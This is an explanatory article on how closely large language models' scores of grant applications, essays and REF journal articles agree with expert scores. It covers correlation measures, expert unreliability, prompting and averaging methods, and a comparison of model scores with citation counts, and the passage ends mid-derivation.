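# How well do large language models' scores of text quality match those of experts?

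## What does it mean for a model's scores to correlate with an expert's?

A large language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned the patterns of written language from an enormous body of text and responds to users by generating likely text. If a user gives it an essay or a grant application with a set of marking criteria and asks for a score, it will nearly always give one, along with plausible reasons. Researchers have tried to determine whether these scores are worth anything by comparing them with experts' scores.

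The interest is partly practical, because universities, journals and funders depend on academics to grade one another's work, and academics are often unwilling. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, report that reviewers turn down nine in ten requests from UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the UK government's research funding.

In the basic study, qualified readers give each document in a set a numerical score for quality, against stated criteria. A language model then scores the same documents, with instructions as close as possible to those the experts had, and the researcher compares the two sets of scores. The expert scores serve as the reference, which many papers call the gold standard. These studies vary widely in size. For *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?* (2024), Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the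 University of Sheffield, scored 51 of his own articles and then had ChatGPT score them. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, with the scores that the original reviewers gave them.

### Getting the order right and the marks wrong

Suppose an expert and a model each score five documents on a scale from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented. Rank 1 is the weakest document.

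| Document | Expert score | Model score | Expert rank | Model rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5.3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The usual measure of agreement in this field is a rank correlation, Spearman's rho. To calculate it, one replaces the scores with ranks, takes the difference between the two ranks of each document, squares the differences and adds them up. With n documents and a sum of squared differences S,

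rho = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)).

Here S is 4 and n is 5, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two identical orders give 1, two exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. (Where documents tie, they share the average of the ranks they occupy, and one computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks instead of using this shortcut. Real expert scores tie constantly, since a six-point scale has only six places to put things.)

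The model's scores are very inaccurate as marks. Every one is too high, by 1.86 points on average, and the worst document gets 4.6 from the model and 1 from the expert. But a funder with money for two projects would pick D and E using either set of scores.

Real models behave much like this one. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model, was one of the models in the UK grant study. Its average scores in the four funding calls were between 4.61 and 4.86 out of 6, while the reviewers' averages were between 4.09 and 4.37. Gemma's scores also had less than half the spread of the reviewers' scores in every call. ChatGPT scored Thelwall's articles similarly. On a scale from 1* to 4*, it gave 3* two thirds of the time and never gave 1*, and its scores were off by 0.8 of a star on average.

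This is why most of these studies report rank correlation instead of accuracy. If a model is uniformly generous, its scores are easy to correct, at least in principle. Thelwall and colleagues point out that one can subtract a constant and multiply by another to bring them onto the human scale. This rescaling doesn't help if the model puts documents in the wrong order. Many decisions also depend on the order. Sandström and Thelwall note that funders essentially start at the top of a ranked list and stop when the money runs out.

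Rho measures only whether two sets of scores put the texts in the same order, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are far apart. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a worker who rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 9, where 7 is good enough to use, while a model rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Rho is 1, but three of the summaries are good enough to use by the worker's scores and none are by the model's. Lyu and Thompson also tested 33 set-ups of language models as judges of AI-written answers to workplace tasks. All 33 ordered the answers better than chance, but the share of answers they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for workers with experience of the job. Most of these judges were too harsh, whereas the models that scored grants were too generous, so one cannot assume the direction of the error. A high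 rho therefore cannot support a claim such as "40% of these articles are excellent" unless someone has first calibrated the model against a batch of human scores.

### The other measures

Studies also use four other statistics. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever the line's height or steepness. Thelwall observes that it would be a perfect 1 if a model gave 1* to every 3* article and 2* to every 4* article. Kendall's tau is the share of document pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Weighted kappa measures agreement on the scores themselves, beyond what chance would produce, and penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between documents rather than differences between the people who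 scored the same document.

The choice among them matters more than one might expect. For the five invented documents r is 0.82 and tau is 0.6, because eight of the ten possible pairs are in the expert's order and two are reversed. Weighted kappa is far lower. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, gives a close approximation for the usual version, which penalises the square of each disagreement. One multiplies r by

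2 × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two sets of scores and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, a measure of spread. That factor is 1 when the means and spreads match and shrinks as they part. For the five documents it brings 0.82 down to about 0.14. Research on automated essay scoring mostly uses weighted kappa and research on journal articles mostly uses rho, so a figure from one can look much better or worse than a figure from the other for no reason to do with the models.

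Sandström and Thelwall rejected the intraclass correlation for comparing a model's scores with an expert's. It is the natural choice for comparing two human reviewers, but it assumes that both scorers use the same range of the scale, and models tend to give the same high score repeatedly.

### What a correlation of 0.26 looks like

Kendall's tau is easier to interpret than rho because it converts directly into the share of document pairs that a model and the experts rank in the same order. That share is (1 + tau)/2, and guessing would give 50%. Thelwall and colleagues found a tau between 0.15 and 0.22 for Gemma 3 27B on UK grant applications, or agreement on 57% to 61% of pairs.

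Most papers do not report tau, but readers can estimate it from r. When both sets of scores roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r), a formula known as Greiner's relation (*Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach*, 2017). The share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the experts is then about 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For normal data, Spearman's rho is (6/π) × arcsin(r/2) (*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, 2010). This puts rho within about 0.02 of r, so readers can use either one to look up approximate values in the table below.

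| Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 58% |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.5 means that the model puts one pair of documents in three in the wrong order. The figures in the table are averages over all pairs, so the model will do better than average when one document is much better than the other, and little better than chance when the two are nearly equal.

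### Why a perfect judge would not score 1

Experts disagree with one another, often badly, so the expert scores we have treated as the truth so far are an imperfect standard. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average agreement between reviewers was 0.34 on the intraclass correlation (pooled with squared Pearson correlations) and only 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, which is related to weighted kappa. Grant reviewers agree no better. In the UK study, two reviewers' scores for the same application correlated at 0.24 on average. The disagreement has no obvious cause. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) searched 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for factors associated with disagreement. It found several, including the reviewers' gender, but most of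 the effects were small.

The standard way to handle this comes from classical test theory, a branch of the statistics of examinations. As Uto describes it, each expert score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average a document would receive if an unlimited number of suitable reviewers read it, and the error depends on which reviewer it happened to get. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from the true scores. The correlation between two independent reviewers' scores estimates the reliability of a single reviewer's scores.

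A judge who knew every true score exactly would correlate with the experts' scores at the square root of their reliability, which is the ceiling. The covariance between the true scores and the experts' scores is the variance of the true scores, since the experts' errors are unrelated to the true scores. Dividing this by the two standard deviations leaves the standard deviation of the true scores over that of the experts' scores, which is the square root of the reliability. If two reviewers correlate at 0.3, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at only √0.3, or about 0.55.

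Averaging several reviewers raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k reviewers, when r is the correlation between any two of them:

reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose each proposal has three reviewers, and any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3. The reliability of the mean score is then 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. Even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the mean at no more than the square root of this, 0.75. If a language model's scores correlate with the mean at 0.30, the correction for unreliability gives 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. This estimates how well the model's scores would correlate with scores free of random disagreement.

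Whether 0.30 is a good correlation depends on what the model is meant to replace. Uto also derives the correlation that one more human reviewer would achieve with the mean of the existing ones. It is the square root of the product of a single score's reliability and the mean's reliability. In the invented case, that is √(0.3 × 0.5625), or 0.41. The model's correlation is somewhat lower than an ordinary fourth reviewer's would be, and much lower than a perfect judge's.

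A model can correlate better with the average of several reviewers than the reviewers do with each other, and still be worse than any of them, so the agreement between reviewers is too low to treat as the ceiling. Uto simulated essay scores with varying amounts of noise. At the noisiest setting, two raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other, while a predictor given the true scores reached 0.80 against their average. In the UK grant study, Gemma correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score, which looks better than the 0.24 between reviewers. The fair comparison is with one reviewer at a time, and there Gemma's correlation was 0.19.

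A correlation can stay low even after correcting for noise in the human ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a paper on how safe streets look to people, a model's estimates correlated at 0.262 with the average human rating. Noise limited the highest achievable correlation to 0.737, so the corrected figure is 0.355. Noise therefore explained only a little of the model's poor result.

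The corrected figure is also hard to interpret, because the theory assumes that disagreement is random. Sandström and Thelwall note that disagreement among grant reviewers is often systematic, as when one cares most about originality and another about whether the plan is feasible. The true score then becomes a blend of several ideas of quality, which no single reviewer may hold. A prejudice that all reviewers share counts as part of the true score rather than as error, so a model that has picked up the same prejudice correlates better with that score. Still, some allowance for disagreement is better than none, since a mediocre uncorrected correlation could equally well reflect a weak model or noisy reviewers.

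### Similar documents are harder to rank

The mix of documents also affects a correlation, regardless of the model's skill. Without A and B, the two weakest of the five invented documents, rho falls from 0.8 to 0.5, though the model's scores have not changed. Statisticians call this range restriction. When documents are closer in quality, errors of the same size have more effect on their order. In the example with three reviewers, halving the spread of true quality would lower the ceiling for a perfect judge from 0.75 to 0.49.

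Thelwall's 51 articles included some that journals had rejected and some that he had not thought worth submitting. Across all 51, his scores and ChatGPT's average scores correlated at 0.509 (Pearson's r). For the 34 articles that he had rated 2.5* or higher, the correlation was 0.200. That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that the data leave plausible) from −0.148 to 0.504, so the size of the drop is unreliable. But a drop is what one would expect from range restriction. Conversely, a researcher who picks documents from the two extremes and leaves out the middle will get a higher correlation than the full set would give.

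### The REF and its missing scores

Thelwall took his star ratings from the Research Excellence Framework, or REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, and a good part of the evidence on language models rests on it. Its results steer the block grants that universities receive for research. According to REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* (2022), 157 institutions took part in the last round. They submitted 185,594 outputs, mostly articles and books, to panels of experts in 34 fields, known as units of assessment. The panels rated each output for originality, significance and rigour:

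- 4*: world-leading
- 3*: internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards
- 2*: recognised internationally
- 1*: recognised nationally
- unclassified: below that standard, or not research by the REF's definition

Outputs counted for 60% of the result, case studies of the effects of research outside universities for 25%, and statements about the research environment for 15%. The panels rated all three on the same star scale, but judged the case studies on reach and significance and the environment on vitality and sustainability. Thelwall explains that two assessors usually scored each output and agreed on a number.

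The REF's scores of individual outputs would be an excellent reference for testing a language model, but they have been deleted. The REF publishes only profiles, which give the percentage of a department's outputs at each level, and it withholds even those where a department submitted three people or fewer. In a notice to researchers, REF 2021 (2020) promised that the results would not identify individuals and that it would delete most personal data within a month of publication. Research Professional News' *Research England cites legal reasons for deleting scores given to individual outputs* quotes Chris Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University, who complained that the deletion hampered evidence-based decisions about the next REF. Steven Hill, who chairs the REF's steering group, has since suggested in Research Professional News that the funding bodies could open the next round's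 data to researchers for a limited time, or keep them in a secure facility. That round's results are due in December 2029, according to a timetable circulated by Universities UK.

When researchers cannot see an article's expert score, they use a proxy, most commonly the average score of the department that submitted the article. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) justifies this on the ground that departments with higher averages tend to have higher scores for their individual articles. That is reasonable, but the proxy also limits how high the correlation can be. If half of a department's articles are 4* and half are 3*, the proxy is 3.5 for all of them, and a model that told the two halves apart perfectly would get no credit for it.

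Thelwall and Yaghi estimate this ceiling from the published profiles. They draw individual scores at random in the proportions given by each department's profile, correlate them with the departmental averages, and repeat this 1,000 times. In their illustration, one department has equal numbers of 4* and 3* articles and the other has nothing above 1*. With 100 articles from each, a flawless model would reach a rho of about 0.94. The more the two departments' scores overlap, the lower the ceiling. Using departmental averages can also inflate the correlation, if the model responds to something other than quality that a strong department's articles have in common.

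## How is a quality score obtained from a language model, and what makes it more accurate?

The REF's page and a half or so of guidance for assessors defines the four star levels and gives examples of what might count towards originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall turned this guidance into instructions for ChatGPT, and most later studies of journal articles have used his procedure with few changes.

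A chat model takes a system prompt, which describes the task in general, and a user prompt, which supplies the particular case. For REF articles, the system prompt is the assessors' guidance almost word for word. Thelwall and Yang explain in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) that the main change is a new first sentence that describes the model as an academic expert. The system prompt has four versions because the REF wrote separate guidance for four broad areas of research. The user prompt is little more than "Score this article", followed by the title and abstract or the full text. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues used the same two prompts with private expert scores in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026).

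Each document should be scored in a new chat session. In his first study, Thelwall began by uploading one article after another to the same chat, and ChatGPT returned long runs of identical scores, apparently because the earlier articles were affecting the later ones. The model must also be given the document's text. In *Evaluating research quality with Large Language Models*, Thelwall (2025) found that when he entered an article's web address instead, ChatGPT usually assessed an unrelated paper. When given only the words "An experiment to ...", it completed the title and rated the imaginary article 3*.

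The model normally replies with a report that contains a score, but the score can be hard to extract. Thelwall (2026), in *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text*, quotes one reply that scores an article 95 on a four-point scale, and another that gives 3* overall but marks originality out of 5. Researchers therefore write programs that search for patterns, such as a number after "Overall score". If a report has separate scores for originality, significance and rigour but no overall one, the program averages the three. If it gives a range, such as 3* to 4*, the program takes the midpoint. A person reads the reports from which the program can't extract a score.

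Asking for a report as well as a score seems to make the score more accurate. Thelwall tried seven system prompts on his 51 articles with GPT-4o. The full REF guidance gave the highest correlation with his own scores, and a brief prompt that did not ask for reasons gave by far the lowest. A plausible explanation is that a language model generates each word from the words before it, so a score that follows an analysis can depend on it. More guidance isn't always better. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee finance papers and checked which ones leading journals later published. When they also gave it a published guide for referees, which stresses a paper's importance, its overall score stopped predicting publication.

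### Abstract or full text?

Thelwall's 2025 study also varied how much of each article the model received. He ran every combination 30 times in July 2024 and averaged the scores. The full texts lacked tables, figures and references. These are the rank correlations with his own scores:

| Model | Title only | Title and abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.434 | 0.674 | 0.625 |
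| GPT-4o mini | not reported | 0.571 | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 0.678 | 0.675 |

The highest correlation, about 0.67, came from the title and abstract. Because the sample was only 51 articles, all by one author who also scored them, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. That is too wide to show that abstracts are better than full texts, particularly for GPT-4o, where the two are practically equal. The safer conclusion is that the full text brought no visible benefit. Thelwall cites a similar result for conference submissions, where ChatGPT-3.5's predictions correlated with reviewers' scores at 0.282 from abstracts and 0.091 from full texts.

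Most of the large studies that followed used only titles and abstracts, which are also cheaper to process and easier to obtain, so the model has to judge an article's rigour from its authors' own summary. This small amount of text can be enough, for reasons that depend on what the models respond to.

### Why an average beats a single score

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce a score of 4 on one run and 5 on the next. Suppose a document has an 80% chance of getting a 4 and a 20% chance of getting a 5. Most single runs will give it a 4, the same score as a document that gets a 4 every time. But five runs will typically give four 4s and one 5, and the average of 4.2 places it above the other document.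 The occasional 5 reflects the model's uncertainty and shows that the score might have been higher, not lower.

Averaging repeated scores matters a great deal when a model gives nearly every article the same score. In an example from Thelwall, four articles deserve 4*, 3*, 2* and 1*, and a model scores each of them five times. Its most common score for each article is 3*, but the averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, which rank the articles correctly.

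The first few runs bring most of the gain. In the case of the 4s and 5s, the standard deviation is 0.4 for a single score and 0.4/√n for the average of n runs, which is 0.18 for five runs and 0.07 for thirty. Thelwall suggests that five runs are enough for general purposes.

In Thelwall's first study, single runs of ChatGPT-4 correlated with his own scores at 0.281 on average, while the mean of 15 runs correlated at 0.509. If the runs behaved like equally reliable reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that any two of them correlated at about 0.26, and that averaging more runs could not have raised the correlation with his scores above about 0.56. Averaging removes only the random part of a model's error, so it does not correct a model's consistent overrating of a certain kind of article.

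*Can small and reasoning large language models score journal articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2026) tested a range of models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,780 health and life science articles from the REF, using titles and abstracts. Each article had two reference scores, the average score of the department that submitted it and a score from Thelwall, who is not a specialist in any of the six fields. The mean of five runs correlated better with the reference scores than a single run did in all 16 comparisons.

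Averaging repeated scores can add very little accuracy if a model's scores hardly vary. In *Can smaller large language models evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2025) ran Gemma 3 27B five times on each of 104,187 REF articles, and 95.7% of them received the same score every time. Averaging raised the correlations by 2% at most.

### Reading the probabilities directly

If averaging works because it estimates the probability of each score, obtaining those probabilities directly might save money. In April 2025, Thelwall and Yang tried two ways of doing this with GPT-4o mini on 96,800 REF articles, using the departmental average as their reference.

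The first method tried was to ask the model for the percentage chance that an article belonged at each star level, then calculate a weighted average from the answers. This worked much worse than asking for a score. For more than half of the requests about health and life science articles, the model returned the same list: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. These percentages also did not match the scores it gave. When it scored the articles for which it had returned this list, over 90% of the scores were 3* and none were 1*, although the list gave 1* a 10% chance.

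The other method averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model computes for it when generating its answer. OpenAI's programming interface can return the five most likely tokens at each position, with the logarithms of their probabilities. In one example, the answer was 3*, and the log probabilities were −0.0032 for "3", −5.753 for "2" and −9.878 for "4". Taking exponentials gives probabilities of 0.9968, 0.0032 and 0.00005, and the weighted average is 2.997. An article with a slightly larger chance of a 4 would get a slightly higher average, even though the model's answer would be 3* for both.

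These weighted scores correlated with the departmental averages a little better than the usual scores did. They were the best of the methods tested in 24 of the 34 fields, which contain 98% of the articles, but in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. The method works only if the score comes almost at once, so the model cannot write a report first. Without the probabilities, these short answers did worse than the usual ones, but the weighting more than made up for the difference. Short replies also make the method cheap, but some companies do not reveal the token probabilities it needs. Thelwall and Yang note that Google's Gemini did not in 2025.

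### Changing the wording

Varying the prompt is another way to get more varied scores. Thelwall (2026), in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen large language model scores*, tested 58 versions of the user prompt on Gemma 3 27B, submitting about 1.7 million prompts with the same 2,780 health and life science articles. Some versions replaced "score" with "rate", "grade" or "assess". Others invited fractional scores, although the REF scale has none.

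Small changes to the prompt's wording noticeably affected accuracy. Thelwall found that when the prompt told Gemma to score an article "based on the title and abstract", correlations with his own scores were mostly around 0.2. Most comparable prompts without the phrase reached 0.33 to 0.35. Allowing fractional scores also helped. In one run with whole numbers only, Gemma gave 3* to 2,643 of the 2,780 articles. When the prompt allowed "a value between", Gemma used at least 14 different values, and the average correlation rose from 0.348 to 0.377.

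None of this amounts to a recipe for the perfect prompt. The wordings that suited Gemma tended to be the worst ones for GPT-4.1 mini, for which inviting fractions lowered the correlation. Thelwall's advice is to average over many wordings, and he gives these correlations for five other models, which he ran once with each wording:

| Model | Average for one wording | Best wording | Mean of all 58 scores |
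|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Magistral Small | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.286 |

The last column compares 58 runs with one, and averaging 58 runs of a single wording would presumably have produced much of the same gain. Gemma's results are a fairer test because they use ten runs either way. Mixing wordings beat the average single wording in 15 of 16 groups of similar prompts, usually by a small amount, such as 0.373 against 0.348. Mixing also protects against happening to choose a bad wording, which a researcher couldn't detect without expert scores to check against. Llama 4 Scout's worst wording had a correlation of 0.027.

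Variety may also explain why few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few examples with their correct scores, can help. Thelwall and Mohammadi put four example articles, one at each star level, before the article to be scored. This raised the correlation with departmental averages in nine of ten tests, but the correlation with Thelwall's scores in only six of ten. Llama 4 Scout sometimes scored the examples too. The examples were often hard to use, since even one REF field covers very different work. In one case, Qwen3 compared a study relevant to forest management with an example about flatworms. Thelwall and Mohammadi suspect that the examples helped mainly by making the scores more varied, since the examples changed from run to run.

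### Comparing documents in pairs

All of these methods ask for a number, and the numbers bunch together. Pairwise comparison asks instead which of two documents is better, so the model can't give both of them 3*. The usual way to turn many such answers into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each document i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

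P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose a language model compares each pair of three documents, A, B and C, 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times and A beats C 12 times. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the strengths that make these results most likely, which are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A then has a 4/(4+2) chance of beating B, B has a 2/(2+1) chance of beating C, and A has a 4/(4+1) chance of beating C. Over 15 comparisons per pair, the expected wins are 10, 10 and 12, which match the results exactly, though real results rarely fit this well. Only the ratios between the strengths matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

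A computer finds the strengths by repeated calculation, starting with every strength at 1. For each document, it divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two strengths, then adds up the results. The document's new strength is its number of wins divided by this total. A has 22 wins, so its first new strength is 22/(15/2 + 15/2), or 1.47. B's is 1.00 and C's is 0.53. Further rounds bring the ratios to 4 : 2 : 1.

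The model can also estimate the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, the odds for A over C are 4 to 1. This is useful because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of documents. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, and the 2,267 applications in the UK grant study would form more than 2.5 million. Language models can favour whichever document comes first, so it is safer to run each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

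Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of using a rating scale, but it doesn't help if the model can't tell which text is better. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah in which a language model was asked to pick the better of two abstracts and was wrong more often than right.

### Training on past scores

Unlike the methods above, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It trains the model further on documents with known expert scores, so that the model's scores come closer to the experts'.

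Rescaling a model's scores provides part of the benefit of fine-tuning more easily. For his 51 articles, Thelwall found that multiplying GPT-4o's average score by 2.05 and subtracting 3.4 reduced its typical error from 0.62 to 0.50 of a star. He derived the formula from the same articles, so this somewhat overstates the improvement. He recommends that others score at least 50 articles of their own to find a suitable formula. Unlike rescaling, fine-tuning can also change the order of the documents. A fine-tuned model could learn, for instance, that a particular funder's reviewers care more about feasibility than originality, but it could also learn their prejudices.

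There is little evidence that fine-tuning works for scoring research quality. Thelwall and Yang's review of other text classification tasks found conflicting results: in one study, fine-tuned small models outperformed much larger ones, but in another, GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning did about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-4o. In the closest test that Thelwall and Mohammadi cite, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried several methods, including fine-tuning, on 15,000 biomedical articles. Agreement with a proxy for quality was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.059. In 2023, Thelwall and colleagues used conventional machine learning to predict REF scores from citation data and words in titles and abstracts. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.028 in art and design to 0.562 in clinical medicine. Repeating this work with a language model would be difficult because the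 REF's individual scores have been deleted.

### Do stronger models score better?

A model's size affects the accuracy of its scores somewhat, although very small models do badly. Size is usually given as the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Thelwall and Mohammadi tested four sizes of Gemma 3 in six fields. The version with 1 billion parameters was too weak to be useful, the one with 4 billion did poorly in two fields, and the one with 12 billion worked in all six.

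Above that size, the differences shrink. On the 104,187 REF articles, the average correlation with departmental scores was 0.285 for GPT-4o, 0.252 for GPT-4o mini and 0.239 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's correlation was thus 84% of GPT-4o's, as Thelwall notes. Anyone can download Gemma and run it on their own machines, so a funder or journal could keep confidential documents in-house with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

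Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had no clear advantage in Thelwall and Mohammadi's tests and took five to ten times as long. Some of their reasoning repeated itself without making progress. The tests used abstracts, which may contain too little to reason about, so the result might not apply to full texts. The reasoning models were also fairly small and dated from 2025.

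The plain average of 23 sets of scores, from different models with and without examples, correlated more strongly with Thelwall's scores (0.463) than the best single set did (0.427). The benefit of averaging was less consistent when the scores were compared with departmental averages, and the best single set did better in five of the six fields. But averaging does not require expert scores, which are needed to identify the best single set.

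Newer models have brought a modest improvement. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) compared three OpenAI models on 107,212 REF articles. GPT-4o was slightly better than GPT-4o mini in most fields, and the later GPT-5 mini had higher correlations than either overall. Lu and colleagues (October 2026) found less change between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both models' scores for correctness predicted which finance papers would reach a leading journal, but their scores for originality and significance did not.

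A stronger model's scores may be further from the experts' than a weaker model's. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of papers on microbes and cancer, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano both gave papers about the same ratings as the experts did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave considerably higher ratings than the experts, and higher ratings than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Higher ratings do not necessarily change the order in which a model ranks the papers.

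The newest models in all these scoring tests belong to the GPT-5 family, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, so the results may understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026) used later models, but it counted their critical comments on 74 papers instead of asking for scores, on the assumption that weaker papers would attract more comments. The counts identified the better of two papers 83% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 74% of the time with Claude Opus 4.7. The better paper was determined by a proxy for quality, and these percentages are not directly comparable with the REF correlations. Still, they raise the possibility that the number of faults a strong model finds is a better guide to a paper's rank than the score it gives.

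## How well do the scores match experts on published journal articles?

The largest tests on journal articles use the REF. Thelwall and Yaghi ran the first that covered all 34 of its fields. In each field they took 100 articles from the departments with the highest average scores and 100 from those with the lowest, though three small fields had fewer than 200 articles in total. GPT-4o mini scored every title and abstract 30 times, and Thelwall and Yaghi correlated each article's mean score with its department's average.

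Rho was positive in 33 fields and negative only in clinical medicine, at −0.12. The positive values ranged from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. Correlations were high in the other health and life sciences and somewhat lower in the physical sciences and engineering, where mathematics had the lowest. None of the social sciences had a very weak correlation, but those closest to the humanities had the lowest of that group. The arts and humanities had the lowest correlations as a group, with very weak ones in four fields.

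These figures are higher than a fair sample of articles would give, because Thelwall and Yaghi left out departments with middling scores. Their top departments averaged 3.5 stars and their bottom departments about one star less, so the test shows only that the model can tell very good departments' work from fairly good departments' work. The departments also differed in more than quality. In psychology, the top department, at Imperial College London, submitted mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regrowth in rodents. The low-scoring departments submitted social science, including a study of psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic. A model could therefore have done very well here by always scoring laboratory work above interviews, even if it couldn't judge the quality of either.

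Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, dealt with the sampling problem by using nearly all the articles. He removed those with the shortest 10% of abstracts in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini score each of the remaining 107,212 five times. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the departmental averages in every field except classics, and the correlation was statistically significant in 31 of the 34 fields. With all the articles pooled, rho was 0.420 for GPT-4o, 0.416 for GPT-4o mini and 0.444 for the two models' scores combined.

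On a nearly identical set of REF articles, GPT-4o's average correlation within a field was only 0.285, lower than the pooled figure. Pooling probably raises the correlation because it also reflects how well the model ranks whole fields, which doesn't help a panel compare two chemistry articles.

Comparing raw scores between fields is unreliable. Thelwall and Yaghi found that GPT-4o mini gave higher scores than the REF's assessors in the health and natural sciences, and lower scores in architecture and sport. They suspect that the model favours quantitative research because it is more definite. A university that ranked all its staff by the model's scores would therefore place its scientists higher than the assessors' scores would.

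### Are the scores better than citation counts?

Universities and funders already use citation counts as a shortcut for judging articles. Raw counts are hard to compare because older articles have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. Thelwall replaced each count c with ln(1 + c), so that a few highly cited articles would not dominate, and divided the result by the average for the article's field and year. A value of 1 means an article has been cited about as much as is usual for its field and year. He did this with citation data from early 2021, when the REF's assessors were working, and again with data from December 2024.

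| Citation data | Fields where GPT-4o did better | Fields where citations did better | GPT-4o, all articles | Citations, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 26 | 8 | 0.420 | 0.223 |
| December 2024 | 21 | 13 | 0.419 | 0.227 |

The two columns on the right exaggerate the model's lead. Dividing by the field average removes all differences between fields from the citation figures, but the model's scores keep those differences and may benefit from them. The counts of fields are a fairer comparison. They still favour the model, though by less once citations have had time to accumulate. In most fields the gap was too small to be sure of. GPT-4o was clearly better in nine fields, including biology, computer science, engineering and business, while citations were clearly better only in physics.

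Citations also had a small advantage in this comparison, because assessors in some fields could look at citation data while they scored. But Thelwall tried only one citation indicator, and another might have done better. He was also puzzled that nearly four more years of citations made so little difference, even for articles from 2020, which had had almost no time to be cited by early 2021.

The model is most useful in practice for new articles, which have no citations to count. In most fields its scores match experts' scores better than citation counts do, but citation counts are a poor guide to experts' scores, so this doesn't mean the model's scores are accurate.

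### What a departmental average hides

Using departmental averages as a proxy can distort these correlations in either direction.

Let q be an article's actual REF score, d its department's average and m the model's score. Suppose the model responds only to quality, so that two equally good articles get the same score on average wherever they come from. Then, if the relationships are roughly linear,

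corr(m, d) = corr(m, q) × corr(q, d).

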